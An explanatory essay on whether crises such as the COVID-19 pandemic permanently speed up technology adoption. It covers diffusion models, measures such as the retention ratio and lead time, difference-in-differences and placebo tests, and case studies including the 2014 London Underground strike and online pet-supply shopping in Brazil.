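# Do crises speed up technology adoption for good, or only for a while?

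## What it means for a crisis to bring adoption forward

New technologies usually take years or decades to spread through a population, a process economists call diffusion. A crisis can speed this up. When the COVID-19 pandemic closed offices, shops and schools in the spring of 2020, people who had put off video calls or online grocery orders took them up within weeks, and several organisations tried to express the change in years. McKinsey published the best-known estimate that May in *The COVID-19 recovery will be digital*, writing that consumers and businesses had moved five years ahead in digital adoption in around eight weeks. A few weeks earlier, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had spoken of two years' worth of digital transformation in two months, a claim the company repeated in *2 years of digital transformation in 2 months*. In *New technological behaviours will outlast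 the pandemic*, Standage collected similar claims for The Economist, including ten years' growth in three months for American online shopping (which later fell back towards its old path) and a decade of change within a week for British doctors.

Standage also asked how much of this would "snap back", and pointed out that transport, property prices and the layout of cities depended on the answer. Many smaller decisions depend on it too. A retailer that builds warehouses for a permanent jump in online shopping loses money if shoppers return to the high street. If the jump lasts, a few months of disruption can achieve what years of advertising and subsidy did not. The evidence of 2020 could not settle the question. 75 percent of people using digital channels for the first time told McKinsey that they would continue, but they were stating an intention while they still had few alternatives.

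Any claim that a crisis put adoption "years ahead" depends on an estimate of how use would have grown without the crisis, which nobody can observe. In McKinsey's survey of executives, *How COVID-19 has pushed companies over the technology tipping point*, the average share of customer interactions that were digital rose from 36 percent in December 2019 to 58 percent in July 2020. That was three years of progress at the average pace of 2017 to 2019. But the share was 20 percent in both June 2017 and May 2018, then gained 16 points in the next 19 months. At that faster pace, the pandemic jump equals only a little over two years of progress.

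### The diffusion curve

The path over time of the share of people or firms that use a technology is its diffusion curve. It often has the shape of an S: slow at first, steep in the middle, flat at the end. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted such curves to the spread of hybrid seed across the United States and reduced the differences between regions to three numbers, for when adoption began, how fast it went and where it stopped. The usual formula is the logistic function, which Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *Technology Diffusion*, give in a form equivalent to

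L(t) = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

Here L(t) is the share of users in year t, K is the ceiling, b is the speed, and a shifts the curve earlier or later. Use reaches half its ceiling in year −a/b, when it also grows fastest.

A technology with a ceiling of 80 percent, a speed of 0.5 and a = −5 is used by 3.8 percent of the population in year 4, 21.5 percent in year 8, 40 percent in year 10 and 58.5 percent in year 12. If a crisis in year 8 immediately lifted use from 21.5 to 40 percent, adoption would be two years ahead of the trend. The same jump of 18.5 points in year 4 would lift use to 22.3 percent, which the trend reaches just after year 8, so adoption would be about four years ahead. A smaller rise in use can therefore support a claim of many years if the technology was still growing slowly when the crisis arrived.

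Why the curve bends this way is less settled. In some of the theories that Comin and Mestieri review, people hold back because they can learn about the technology only from existing users. In others, they adopt at different times because the technology would cost or earn them different amounts. One forced trial during a crisis may permanently fix a lack of information, but people who had held back because of cost have reason to give the technology up once costs return to their earlier levels.

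A related model, which Bass (1969) tested on eleven consumer durables, separates two sources of adoption. *The Bass Model* (Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn, 2007) gives the chance that someone who has not yet bought a product buys it now as p + q × (the share of eventual buyers who already have it). Here p is outside influence, which acts on everyone regardless of how many others have bought, and q is imitation. In the worked example, a room temperature control unit, p is 0.1 and q is 0.41, so the chance is 10 percent a year at launch and 18.2 percent once a fifth of the market owns the unit. A crisis resembles a short burst of outside influence. The extra buyers it creates keep attracting others through imitation, even after the crisis has ended.

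The Bass model covers only first purchases and assumes that buyers never give the product up. The traditional approach that Comin and Mestieri describe similarly assumes that an adopter pays once and can then use the technology indefinitely at no further cost. These assumptions are reasonable for a refrigerator but much less so for a video consultation. In a model where users can't quit, every jump in adoption lasts, so a good fit to such a model is not evidence that crisis users stayed.

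### Adoption, use and sales

Adopting a technology is different from using it a lot. The traditional measure counts a company as an adopter whether one worker uses a machine or everyone does. Comin and Mestieri give the example of payment cards, where the number of transactions per person equals the fraction of people who have a card multiplied by the number of transactions per cardholder. The distinction affects the S-curve. When researchers tested the logistic curve on data that included intensity of use, it fitted poorly in 53 percent of the 3,921 technology-country pairs they could test.

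After a crisis, the share of people who use a technology can hold steady while average use falls. Suppose 20 percent of people order groceries online ten times a year, and a lockdown raises this to 50 percent and twenty times. Afterwards nobody stops, but all customers, old and new, order only six times a year. The share of adopters is still two and a half times what it was before the lockdown, but annual orders per person across the whole population, which rose from two to ten, have fallen to three. The figures Microsoft published for Teams in April 2020 could diverge in the same way. The company reported 75 million daily active users, and a peak of more than 200 million meeting participants and 4.1 billion meeting minutes in a single day. A person who joins five meetings in a day counts as five participants but one active user, so an employee who later drops from five meetings a day to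 one does not change the user count.

Sales are a third quantity, and they can fall while the stock of equipment in use grows. With the values from the temperature-control example and a market of 16 million units, the Bass formula gives yearly sales that peak at about 2.5 million in year 4 and drop to 1.9 million in year 6. Over those two years the number of owners rises from 8.6 million to 12.9 million. A surge in sales can wrongly suggest a lasting gain if it consists of borrowed demand, meaning purchases that buyers made early because of a crisis and that reduce later sales. The stock then ends up where it would have been anyway. The stock of long-lived goods also responds slowly to sales. If drivers replace one car in fifteen each year and 30 percent of new cars are electric, the electric share of all cars on the road rises by at most two percentage points a year.

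### Paths after a shock

The simplest outcome is a temporary spike. For example, use of a technology might stay at 5 percent for years, jump to 30 percent during an emergency, and then fall back to 5 percent. Most of the technologies that spread in 2020 were already growing, however, and for them there are three other possibilities. The table shows these for the logistic example, with a crisis in year 8 that lifts use to 40 percent.

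| Share of users (percent) | Year 8 | Year 10 | Year 12 | Year 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No crisis | 21.5 | 40.0 | 58.5 | 70.5 |
| Return to trend by year 10 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 58.5 | 70.5 |
| Lasting shift, old growth rate | 40.0 | 58.5 | 70.5 | 76.2 |
| Lasting shift, speed raised to 0.75 | 40.0 | 65.4 | 76.2 | 79.1 |

In a return to trend, use ends up on the counterfactual path, but it doesn't have to fall to get there. In the second row, it stays flat for two years while the trend catches up. Anyone who compared year 10 with the months before the crisis would see that use had nearly doubled and might credit the crisis with the whole increase. In a lasting shift, use stays above the trend. If the growth rate is unchanged, the whole curve moves two years to the left, but the gap shrinks from 18.5 to 5.7 percentage points as both paths approach the ceiling. That is one reason to track both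 the share of the peak gap that survives (the retention ratio) and the number of years by which use is ahead of the trend (the lead time). In the last row, the crisis has also changed the growth rate, for example because new users attract others or because suppliers improve the product.

All of these paths end at 80 percent. If that ceiling is fixed, a crisis can at most bring use forward by some years. Adoption stays permanently higher only if the ceiling rises, for example because a change in the law opens the technology to people who could not use it before.

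Hybrid corn is the textbook case of the smooth S-curve, but its adoption jumped after a drought. Sutch (2008), in *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests*, calculates that in the Depression hybrid seed cost an Iowa farmer about $3 an acre, while corn sold for 32 cents a bushel. The seed therefore had to add roughly nine bushels an acre to pay for itself, but field trials showed gains of only four to six, and most farmers waited. In the severe drought of 1936, hybrids survived visibly better than ordinary corn, and in 1937 their share of planted acreage rose by 21.2 percentage points in Iowa and 22.3 in Illinois. Sutch (2011), in *The Impact of the 1936 Corn Belt Drought on American Farmers’ Adoption*, argues that the change lasted because seed companies spent their new revenue on research. The varieties that followed also did better in normal years, so farmers had no reason to go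 back when the rain returned.

The drought's own contribution is open to dispute. Indiana lay largely outside the worst-hit area and still gained 17.4 points in 1937, and the US Department of Agriculture was promoting hybrid seed at the same time. Meyers and Rhode, in *Yield Performance of Corn under Heat Stress*, found that hybrids tolerated heat better than ordinary corn in Iowa but not in the other states they examined. Roberts, in *Discussion of "Causes of Hybrid Corn Adoption from 1933 to 1955"*, accepts that drought hastened the first wave but thinks hybrids would have spread without it "only a year or two later". If so, the drought brought a lasting change forward only slightly, and the head start no longer mattered by 1960, when hybrids covered 96 percent of corn acreage.

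A crisis can also hold adoption back, as it did for the farmers who waited during the Depression. Anzoategui, Comin and colleagues (2016), in *Endogenous Technology Adoption and R&D as Sources of Business Cycle Persistence*, followed 26 production technologies in Britain and the United States between 1947 and 2003. They measured speed as the yearly change in the logarithm of the ratio of adopters to non-adopters. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 percent, this equals b. Speed fell when the economy was weak. They estimated that output 3 percent below trend would cut a speed of 0.5 to about 0.39. For the recession of 2008–09, they had data on only three technologies, all in British firms: broadband access, buying online and selling online. The average speed for these dropped by 75 percent, and after the recession it settled about 10 percent below its average. Such a slowdown moves the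 curve to the right even if nobody stops using a technology.

### What different crises do

Whether a crisis hastens or delays adoption depends largely on what it changes. Some crises take away the old option, as the pandemic did when it closed offices, classrooms and many clinics. In November 2016 India's government cancelled banknotes that made up 86 percent of the currency by value, which left people short of cash and pushed many of them towards digital payments. On a small scale, a two-day strike on the London Underground in February 2014 closed stations and made commuters look for other routes. When the old option returns, people choose again, but by then they have tried the alternative and may own the equipment for it.

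Other shocks leave the old option available but change its price. The oil shock of 2026 raised the cost of running a petrol car relative to an electric one. The American scrappage scheme of 2009, a government response to the recession, paid drivers to trade old cars for more efficient new ones. These incentives weaken when fuel prices fall or the subsidy ends, but cars bought in the meantime stay on the road for years.

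A recession such as that of 2008–09 cuts incomes and raises uncertainty. A firm with less revenue may be unable to afford a new machine, and a firm that cannot predict its sales may wait even if it has the money, because the purchase is hard to undo. But falling sales can also push a firm to save labour, so the effect on automation is hard to predict from theory alone.

Finally, governments change rules in a crisis, as when they relaxed restrictions on telemedicine in 2020. These changes last until they expire or governments repeal them. The pandemic combined all of these shocks, but the mix differed by technology. Patients' use of video appointments depended on clinic closures and new payment rules, while a factory's purchase of a robot depended on its budget and sales forecast.

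## How to tell a lasting shift from a temporary one

Whether a jump in use looks permanent or temporary depends on the baseline. Berke, Calacci and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Amazon Effects and the Limited Impact of COVID-19*, analysed the purchase histories of about 5,000 American Amazon customers. Between 2018 and 2022, these customers' monthly spending, the number of different products they bought and the number of days on which they ordered each grew by more than 85 percent on average. That growth looks large and lasting when compared with 2018, but ordering was already rising steadily before the pandemic. The number of ordering days rose above a straight-line projection of that earlier trend in the first year of the pandemic but was no higher than the projection in 2022, so the pandemic's effect relative to the trend was temporary.

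### Gap, retention ratio and lead time

The simplest way to estimate the counterfactual trend, the path without the crisis, is to extend the growth of earlier years. If U(t) is the observed share of users in year t and C(t) is this trend, the gap between them is

G(t) = U(t) − C(t)

With g for the trend's yearly growth in percentage points, the retention ratio and the lead time are then

retention ratio = G(later) / G(peak)

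lead time = G(later) / g

In a hypothetical example, 10 percent of people use a technology, and the share is growing by one point a year. A crisis immediately raises it to 18 percent, but three years later it has fallen to 15 percent, 3 points below the peak and 5 above the old level. The trend would have reached 13 percent by then. The gap above the trend has therefore shrunk from 8 points to 2, a retention ratio of 25 percent. The lead time is two years, because the trend would have taken that much longer to reach 15 percent.

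The next table keeps the observed figures of 10, 18 and 15 percent and changes only the slope of the trend.

| Growth of the trend (points a year) | Trend after three years (percent) | Remaining gap (points) | Retention ratio | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10.6 | 4.4 | 55% | 22 years |
| 1 | 13 | 2 | 25% | 2 years |
| 2 | 16 | −1 | −12.5% | −6 months |

On the same data, adoption is 22 years ahead of where it would have been without the crisis if the trend is nearly flat, but half a year behind if the trend is steep. The lead time is this sensitive because it is the gap divided by the trend's yearly growth, and a flatter trend both widens the gap and lowers that growth. If the technology was not growing at all, the formula divides by zero and the lead time is meaningless, but the gap and the retention ratio can still be used.

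The retention ratio has a different weakness. It depends on the height of the peak. If use had reached 30 percent for just one month before settling at 18 percent, monthly data would give a ratio of 10 percent. Yearly averages would give a ratio much closer to 25 percent, even though just as many people kept using the technology.

The two measures can differ widely, as they do for home working in the United States. *The Evolution of Working from Home* (Barrero, Bloom and Davis, 2023) puts the share of paid days worked from home at about 5 percent in 2019 and 25 percent in 2023, and equates the rise with about 35 years of pre-pandemic growth. The 35 years are based on the paper's observation that the share had been doubling roughly every 15 years, since a rise from 5 to 25 percent is 2.3 doublings. Assuming linear growth instead gives much longer periods. The share rose from 4 percent in 2016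 to 5 percent in 2019, or a third of a point a year, and at that pace a 20-point rise would take 60 years. At the average pace between 1965, when the share was 0.4 percent, and 2019, it would take about 235 years.

Barrero and colleagues also count from the 2019 level, but the trend would have risen for four more years by 2023, so the lead over the trend that year is closer to 31 years. More recently, WFH Research's *updates September2026* (2026) described the increase as permanent and equivalent to almost 40 years of growth. Home working is decades ahead of its trend, but most of the jump has gone. The share was above 60 percent in May 2020, and only about a third of the peak gap was left in 2023.

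### Difference-in-differences

All these calculations take the counterfactual trend from the technology's own past. They therefore credit the crisis with anything else that changed afterwards, such as a price cut or a better product. Difference-in-differences uses a second group, which the shock did not hit, to estimate what would have happened anyway. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2025), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, define the estimate as the change in the affected group minus the change in the unaffected group:

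effect = (affected after − affected before) − (unaffected after − unaffected before)

If use rises from 10 to 15 percent in a region with a lockdown and from 8 to 11 percent in a region without one, the estimated effect of the lockdown is 5 − 3 = 2 percentage points.

The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the shock both groups would have changed by the same amount on average. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022) show in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* that the affected group's level without the shock would then have been its own earlier level plus the change in the other group, here 10 + 3 = 13 percent. They also assume that nobody reacts to the shock before it arrives.

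The two groups may start from different levels, but they must be growing at the same pace, which is a hard condition to meet when adoption follows an S-curve. Suppose two regions follow the S-curve used earlier, with a ceiling of 80 percent, and one is two years ahead. While the region behind goes from 9.5 to 21.5 percent, the region ahead goes from 21.5 to 40. The method would yield an estimated effect of 6.5 points even though no shock occurred. Researchers usually check whether the groups moved in parallel before the shock, but Roth and colleagues warn that these checks often lack the statistical power to detect a difference.

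A pandemic adds another problem, because it leaves no group untouched. Researchers can compare places with long and short lockdowns, but the short-lockdown places also had a crisis. Write δ for the change that would have happened anyway, and τ for the effect of the crisis on each group:

change in the harder-hit group = δ + τ(hard)

change in the less-hit group = δ + τ(less)

difference = τ(hard) − τ(less)

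The comparison therefore measures the effect of extra exposure. It identifies the difference between the effects on the two groups but not either effect separately, as *Heterogeneous Policy Effects in Comparative Case Studies with Treated-Unit Microdata* (2026) explains for policies that reach two groups at once.

In the invented example, national use was 15 percent after three years, against a trend of 13. Suppose the country has two equally large regions that both started at 10 percent, and use is now 15.5 percent where the lockdown was long and 14.5 percent where it was short. The crisis raised use by 2.5 points in one region and 1.5 in the other, an average of 2, but difference-in-differences gives only 1. If the regions later converged at 15 percent, the estimate would be zero, and a reader might conclude that the effect had faded even though use was 2 points above trend in both.

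Comparing groups hit harder by a crisis with those hit less can miss changes common to both. Economists call this the missing intercept problem. Truth on the Market's *The Invisible Hand Screws Up Your Regression* (2025) explains the name with a regression line, whose slope is how much outcomes vary with exposure. The comparison estimates the slope but not the intercept, which includes any shift common to everyone. The less-hit group can also change because of what happens to the harder-hit one. If employees under a long lockdown start to hold meetings by video, their colleagues in other regions have to join in, and the comparison underestimates the lockdown's effect.

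Researchers can recover both effects if they have a separate estimate of the average. In the example, an average of 2 and a difference of 1 imply effects of 2.5 and 1.5. But when a shock reaches everyone, researchers have to estimate the average from changes over time. *When Does N Buy Precision?* (2026) shows that the error in this estimate shrinks only with the square root of the number of periods, so halving it takes a record four times as long. Adding a million shoppers to the data does not help much. *Estimating the Missing Intercept* proposes a way to estimate the common and group-specific effects together.

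### Placebo tests

A placebo test applies a method to a case in which the right answer should be zero. *A Practical Guide to Counterfactual Estimators for Causal Inference* (2021) describes a version in which researchers pretend that the treatment began several periods early and estimate its effect in those periods. A clear effect suggests that use of the technology was already changing or that the estimate reflects something other than the treatment. *Dynamic causal inference with time series data* (2026) reports a method that passed a placebo test, with an estimated effect on British unemployment that stayed around zero when the treatment was given a randomly chosen date before COVID-19.

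*The Transformation of Broadband Demand* (Orujov, Ismayilov and Huseynzade, 2025) estimates how strongly fixed broadband subscriptions responded to price from 2010 to 2024 in the 27 countries of the European Union and six Eastern Partnership countries (Armenia, Azerbaijan, Belarus, Georgia, Moldova and Ukraine). Between 2010 and 2019, a 10 percent price cut raised subscriptions by about 6 percent in the Eastern Partnership countries and about 1 percent in the EU. From 2020 to 2024, the paper detects no response in either group. A simple before-and-after comparison suggests that the pandemic turned broadband into a necessity that people buy at almost any price.

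Orujov and colleagues then dropped the pandemic years and treated 2015 as the start of an imaginary crisis. They measured the response to price as an elasticity, the percentage change in subscriptions for each 1 percent change in price. In the eastern countries, it moved from −0.59 in 2010–2014 to −0.32 in 2015–2019, a shift of 0.27 that was just statistically significant (p = 0.045). They conclude that the change began around 2015 and that the pandemic accelerated it. Their figures give little support to the claim of acceleration, because the eastern elasticity then moved to −0.03 in 2020–2024, a shift of 0.29, almost the same as in the previous period.

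For the EU, the placebo estimate was 0.08 and not significant (p = 0.31), but it is imprecise enough to be compatible with a shift of 0.2 before 2020. *A Practical Guide to Counterfactual Estimators* recommends a stricter test, in which researchers decide beforehand the largest effect they would count as negligible and then check whether the data can rule out anything larger. The eastern result is also limited, because it comes from six countries and concerns only sensitivity to price. The pandemic may still have brought in subscribers who would otherwise have waited.

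### Where estimates go wrong

Berke and colleagues' records begin in January 2018, so they had only 26 months of data to fit their trend. A short record leaves the slope uncertain, and the uncertainty grows as the line extends. If monthly figures in the invented example scatter randomly around the trend with a standard deviation of one point, a straight line fitted to 24 months predicts the trend three years after the crisis with a standard error of about 1.4 points. The 95 percent range around the predicted 13 percent runs from roughly 10 to 16 percent, so the observed 15 percent could easily be on trend. With ten years of monthly data, the standard error falls to about 0.3 points. Scatter of this size is realistic. The American home-working share ranged from 24.5 to 27.3 percent in the five months to March 2026, according to *Work from Home Rate* (2026), a series in the Federal Reserve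 Bank of St. Louis's FRED database.

A longer record also has a drawback, because an S-curve bends over ten years. On the curve with an 80 percent ceiling, a straight line through years 6 and 8 predicts 45.5 percent use in year 12. Actual use that year is 58.5 percent without any crisis, so the technology appears to be 13 points above trend. A line through years 12 and 14 predicts 94 percent for year 18, well above the ceiling, so use appears to have fallen 16 points short. Straight lines therefore tend to produce false lasting shifts in young technologies and hide real ones in mature technologies.

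The same problem affects estimates of the lead time. The 18.5-point jump in year 4 of that curve put adoption about four years ahead of the trend, but dividing the jump by the trend's growth at that moment, 1.8 points a year, gives a lead of about ten years. When the trend is curved, it is safer to look up the year in which it reaches the observed level. Fitting an S-curve instead of a line solves only part of the problem. In the early years the logistic formula is close to K × e^(a + bt), so a high ceiling K with a low a fits the data about as well as a low ceiling with a high a, even though the two predict very different levels of adoption later on.

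A share can also change because its denominator changes. If 10 of 100 employees work from home and 30 of the others lose their jobs, the share of home workers rises from 10 to 14.3 percent, although nobody has changed their place of work. When the 30 return, the share falls back to 10 percent, although nobody has stopped working from home. Barrero and colleagues note that this happened in 2020, when many people who could not do their jobs at home did not work at all. This inflated the peak, so the retention ratio of about a third understates how much home working lasted. Counting home-working days as well as their share would distinguish a change in home working from a change in the total amount of work.

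Researchers also drew conclusions too early. *The Enduring Effects of COVID-19 on Travel Behavior in the United States* (2021) reports that the share of Americans who ordered groceries online at least once a month rose from about 10 to 19 percent and held steady between two survey waves. It concludes that the new shopping habits would probably last, but both waves took place during the pandemic, and the answers about later behaviour were only what people expected to do. *E-commerce During Covid* (Cavallo, Mishra and Spilimbergo, January 2022) reports a longer-lasting shift to online spending in shops and restaurants. That finding had largely disappeared by October 2023, when a revised version of the 47-country card study came out as *Back to Trend* (Alcedo, Cavallo and colleagues, 2022).

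Even three years may be too short to tell whether a shift will last. In the invented example, the gap shrank from 8 points to 2 over that time. It could have levelled off there, or it could be halving every 18 months, which would leave half a point after six years. One later measurement is not enough to distinguish these cases, so a claim that a shift is permanent needs at least a series of later measurements showing that the gap has stopped shrinking.

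A gap can also stay open because a new shock has replaced the old one. If use had returned to its trend after two years and a second lockdown then lifted it to 15 percent in the third, the retention ratio would still be 25 percent, although nothing had lasted from the first crisis. Alcedo and colleagues observed that the American online share of retail card spending rose again with later waves of infection. A gap that closes and then reopens suggests a second shock but doesn't prove one, since use can also accelerate when new users attract others. It is better to check places that the second shock missed. If use there is back on trend, the first crisis probably left no lasting shift.

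## What people learn when they are forced to try something new

If people keep using a technology after a crisis ends, when the old option is available again, something must have changed for them. They may have learned that the new option suits them better. In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon argued that people "satisfice", meaning that they search until they find an option that is good enough, then stop comparing and follow a rule of thumb. A commuter with a tolerable route takes it every morning and never finds out whether a better one exists. When a crisis closes that route, the commuter has to try another. Once the old route reopens, commuters who prefer the new one keep it and the rest go back.

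Giving up the search early can be sensible, because every trial costs time and trouble. Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015), in *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, use a rule from search theory, due to Martin Weitzman, for when another trial is worthwhile. If people find out at once how good the alternative is, a trial pays as long as its cost c is smaller than the expected gain:

c < ∫ (x − z) dF(x), taken over all x above z

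Here z is the value of the current option, x is the unknown value of the alternative, and F describes how likely the person thinks each value of x is. Values of x below z do not count, because anyone who dislikes the alternative can return to the old option and lose only what they spent on the trial.

Suppose a new service is worth £50 more than the old one to 20 people in 100, and less than the old one to the other 80. Nobody knows in advance which group they belong to, so the expected gain from trying it is £10. If a trial costs £15, nobody tries it. A crisis that closes the old service makes all 100 try the new one, and 20 keep using it after the old one reopens. Each person keeps the new service only if it is worth more to them than the old one when both are available. The new service can therefore gain users permanently even if it is worse for most people and worse on average.

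It had been reasonable for those 20 people not to experiment, because the 100 trials cost £1,500 in total and produced gains of £1,000. To show that people search too little, a researcher also has to compare the gains with the cost of trying.

### The London Underground strike of 2014

Larcom and colleagues studied a 48-hour strike that began on the evening of 4 February 2014 and closed 171 of London's 270 Underground stations for at least part of the time. It was an unusually clean case because every station was open again by the morning of 7 February and the network was unchanged. Commuters who stayed with a new route therefore presumably preferred it.

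The researchers used the numbers of Oyster cards, which are rechargeable travel cards, to follow individual passengers from 19 January to 15 February. They selected 18,113 commuters who had travelled in the morning rush hour on all 18 ordinary working days and on at least one day of the strike. They defined each commuter's usual journey as the pair of entry and exit stations he or she had used most often before the strike.

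They then used difference-in-differences to compare commuters who had left their usual journey during the strike with those who had not. After the strike, the probability of making the usual journey fell by 5.7 percentage points more among those who had left it. To count people who had switched, they examined 6,946 commuters who had made exactly the same journey on all ten working days before the strike. On 14 February, a week after the stations reopened, the share making a different journey was 5.4 points higher among those who had deviated during the strike than among those who had not.

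The result depends on who counts as having been forced. People who changed their journey during the strike may have been more flexible to begin with. If the affected group is defined as commuters whose usual station closed, the difference is only 2.6 points, although this definition misses people who had to change trains at a closed station. Definitions based on unusual travel times give 1.2 to 2.8 points. A University of Cambridge summary put the share at about one in 20 of those whose stations had closed or whose travel times had changed considerably, but the working paper gets that figure only by counting everyone who left their usual journey. Larcom and colleagues (2017) still reported lasting changes in the version published in the Quarterly Journal of Economics. According to Ormerod in *Mind the gap*, that version used data on nearly 100,000 commuters.

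There is good evidence that the commuters who switched had lacked information. The Underground map distorts distances, and Larcom and colleagues found that commuters were generally more likely to switch if the map was badly distorted around their stations. Commuters on slow lines also seemed more likely to switch, but that result was statistically significant under only some definitions. Two days is probably too short to form a new habit, and many people kept experimenting after the strike. One commuter who had always started from Sydenham tried Elverson Road during the strike, alternated between the two stations for a while and then settled on Elverson Road.

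Commuters who had deviated during the strike later spent about 1 percent less time on the network than the comparison group, or 40 seconds a day. The researchers valued this saving at about £380 per person, using an earlier estimate of how much people dislike commuting and assuming that the saving would last four years. By Weitzman's rule, sticking to the usual route would have been rational only if trying another for one day cost more than £380. They found this implausible and concluded that people experiment too little. The 2017 version is more cautious and describes search costs "alone" as an unlikely explanation.

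The strike lengthened these commuters' journeys by an average of 4.5 minutes each way. If 5 percent of them found a better route, the strike would have saved time overall as long as each of those people gained at least 37 seconds a day. The average gain across the whole group was already 40 seconds, so Larcom and colleagues concluded that the strike had probably made the network more efficient.

I would not put much weight on that conclusion.

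If only 5 percent of commuters account for the whole average saving, each of them saved a large amount, about 13 minutes a day or a fifth of their time on the network. The cards also record only the time between entry and exit, so a commuter who gets off a stop early and walks appears to save time even if he or she reaches work no sooner. The records end eight days after the stations reopened, so the four-year figure is an assumption.

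### Learning, habit and set-up costs

People may also keep using a technology out of habit. After enough repetition they use it automatically and no longer compare it with the old option. Or they may keep it because they have already paid a one-off set-up cost. Suppose a piece of equipment costs £60 and would save its owner £10 a year for four years. Someone who knows this will not buy it. But if a crisis forces them to, they have reason to keep using it until it breaks because it still saves them £10 a year, even if they have learned nothing and formed no habit.

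Brazil's electricity rationing of 2001 lasted nine months, which gave habits far more time to form than a two-day strike. Costa and Gerard found that the policy cut residential electricity use by 23 percent and that half of this reduction persisted for at least 12 years, according to a summary from FGV, Costa's institution. Households may have kept their new habits, bought more efficient refrigerators, or discovered that they did not miss a second freezer. We cannot tell from total electricity use which of these explains the lasting reduction.

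One way to separate equipment from habits is to see what happens when people move house. Brandon, Ferraro and colleagues (2026), in *Do The Effects of Nudges Persist?*, did this with 38 American field experiments in which utilities posted reports to randomly chosen households, comparing their energy use with their neighbours'. When a resident moved out, the reports stopped. The resident's habits left too, but equipment such as efficient light bulbs or draught-proofing mostly stayed. Any saving that remained in the home could therefore be credited to equipment:

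total effect = effect through habits + effect through equipment

effect after the move = effect through equipment

Among nearly 140,000 movers, the reports had reduced electricity use by 2.1 percent in the long term, and 52 percent of that saving stayed in the home after they left. So equipment accounted for about 1.1 percentage points and habits for about 1.0. This assumes that the reports did not affect who moved out or in, and that people left the equipment behind. If they took their light bulbs with them, equipment's true share is higher.

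Brandon and colleagues think this could explain why similar comparisons with other people have lasting effects on energy and water use but not on voting, tax compliance or gifts to charity. Households can install equipment that saves energy for years, but there is little they could install that would have a similar lasting effect on whether they vote.

Their method does not separate habit from learning, because a resident who moves takes both along. Knowing how often people repeated the behaviour helps to separate them. In *The Short Run and Long Run Effects of Behavioral Interventions*, an earlier study of the same kind of report, Allcott and Rogers (2012) found that households cut their energy use within days of each of the first few reports, but that the effect faded quickly before the next one came. The savings became steadier only after repeated reports, as households acquired new equipment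 or habits. If they had only lacked information, the first report should have had a more lasting effect.

The three explanations predict different patterns, which researchers could look for after a crisis.

| Explanation | Who should keep using the technology | What should end the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | People who knew little about it before, even after a single trial | A better alternative |
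| Habit | People who used it often or for a long time | A break in routine, such as a new job |
| Set-up cost | People who first bought the equipment or opened an account in the crisis | Equipment that breaks or becomes outdated |

To test these predictions, researchers need to know what each person had used and owned before the crisis, and how often they used the technology during it. Total use before and after the crisis is not enough. Several explanations can also be true at once, and the decision may involve more than one person. *A new equilibrium* (2025), for example, attributes the lasting effect of lockdowns on home working to responses by both employers and employees.

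### Customers who chose to shop online and customers the pandemic pushed

Forecasters often assume that people who take up a technology in a crisis will behave like those who chose it earlier. *Channel Adoption Pathways and Post-Adoption Behavior* (Biswas, Yoganarasimhan and Zhang, 2026) tests this with purchase records from a large Brazilian pet-supplies retailer. All the customers in the study had bought only in the retailer's physical stores during 2019. Of these, 33,246 first bought online between 16 March and 30 April 2020, at the onset of the pandemic, while 12,799 had done so in January or February, without any obvious outside push. Another 573,934 never bought online during the study. The paper compares spending in 2019 with spending from May 2020 to April 2023.

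Customers who had started online in the pandemic later spent about as much as the voluntary adopters. The estimated difference was less than 1 percent of their earlier monthly spending, and its margin of error makes a gap of more than about 3.5 percent unlikely. But the share of their spending that stayed in physical stores was 6.98 percentage points higher than among voluntary adopters, and they moved online more slowly over the following years. A retailer that looked only at the number of online customers, or at their total spending, would have missed this difference.

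The slower move online appeared only among older customers, which Biswas and colleagues interpret as a sign of stronger shopping habits. A loyalty programme that the retailer launched in 2023 gives some further support to the idea that repetition matters. Customers had to activate its offers in the mobile app every month, and those who started buying online through the programme did as much of their later shopping online as voluntary adopters.

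The pandemic group probably included many people who would have gone online anyway. At the pace of January and February, about 9,600 customers would have gone online in those six weeks, or 29 percent of the group. If they behaved like the other voluntary adopters, the difference in store spending for customers who went online because of the pandemic was closer to 10 points than 7.

Even those customers had a choice, because the government classed pet supplies as essential and the retailer's stores stayed open. In the sample, 93 percent of customers never went online, and those who did were presumably more willing than average. A crisis that closed every store might therefore have produced a larger group of reluctant users. Comparisons with the customers who stayed offline are less reliable. Customers who went online increased their monthly spending by 30.6 percent relative to those who didn't,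 but they had already been spending about 60 percent more, and the two groups had not been following parallel trends.

### When people learn that the new option is worse

A forced trial can also put people off. The researchers estimate that about 95 percent of the affected commuters in London did not find a better route. Many of them still learned something useful, because they no longer had to wonder about the alternatives. But a crisis is often a bad time to judge something new. During the strike, the trains that still ran were crowded and less frequent, and Larcom and colleagues think more commuters would have switched if they had experimented on a normal day. Pupils whose first online lessons were hastily arranged may also have formed a poor impression of online teaching.

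If a crisis gives people a bad first impression of a technology, fewer may end up using it than if the crisis had never happened. Suppose that, without a crisis, 10 people in 100 would have tried a technology over the next three years, liked it and kept it. A crisis instead makes all 100 try an overloaded early version. Only 6 keep it, and the others refuse to try it again even after it has improved. After three years, 6 people use it instead of 10.

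Disappointment with online shopping is hard to detect in sales records. Customers of the Brazilian retailer who first bought online during its 2019 Black Friday sale later spent less than voluntary adopters, and the gap equaled 14.2 percent of the sale customers' earlier spending. Because these customers had bought more during the sale, Biswas and colleagues mainly suspect that they bought earlier what they would have bought later, but the researchers also mention disappointment as a possible cause. Each customer's record ends with the last purchase, so the later averages leave out anyone who disliked the website and moved to a competitor.

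## Network effects: India's cash shortage of 2016

During the London Underground strike, a commuter could find a better route whether or not other passengers were experimenting. But customers have no use for a payment app until shops accept it, and shops gain little from accepting it until customers have it. This is a network effect, in which a technology becomes more valuable to each user as others adopt it. A crisis that pushes many people onto such a technology at once makes it more useful, so even people who ignored it during the crisis may have a reason to join afterwards.

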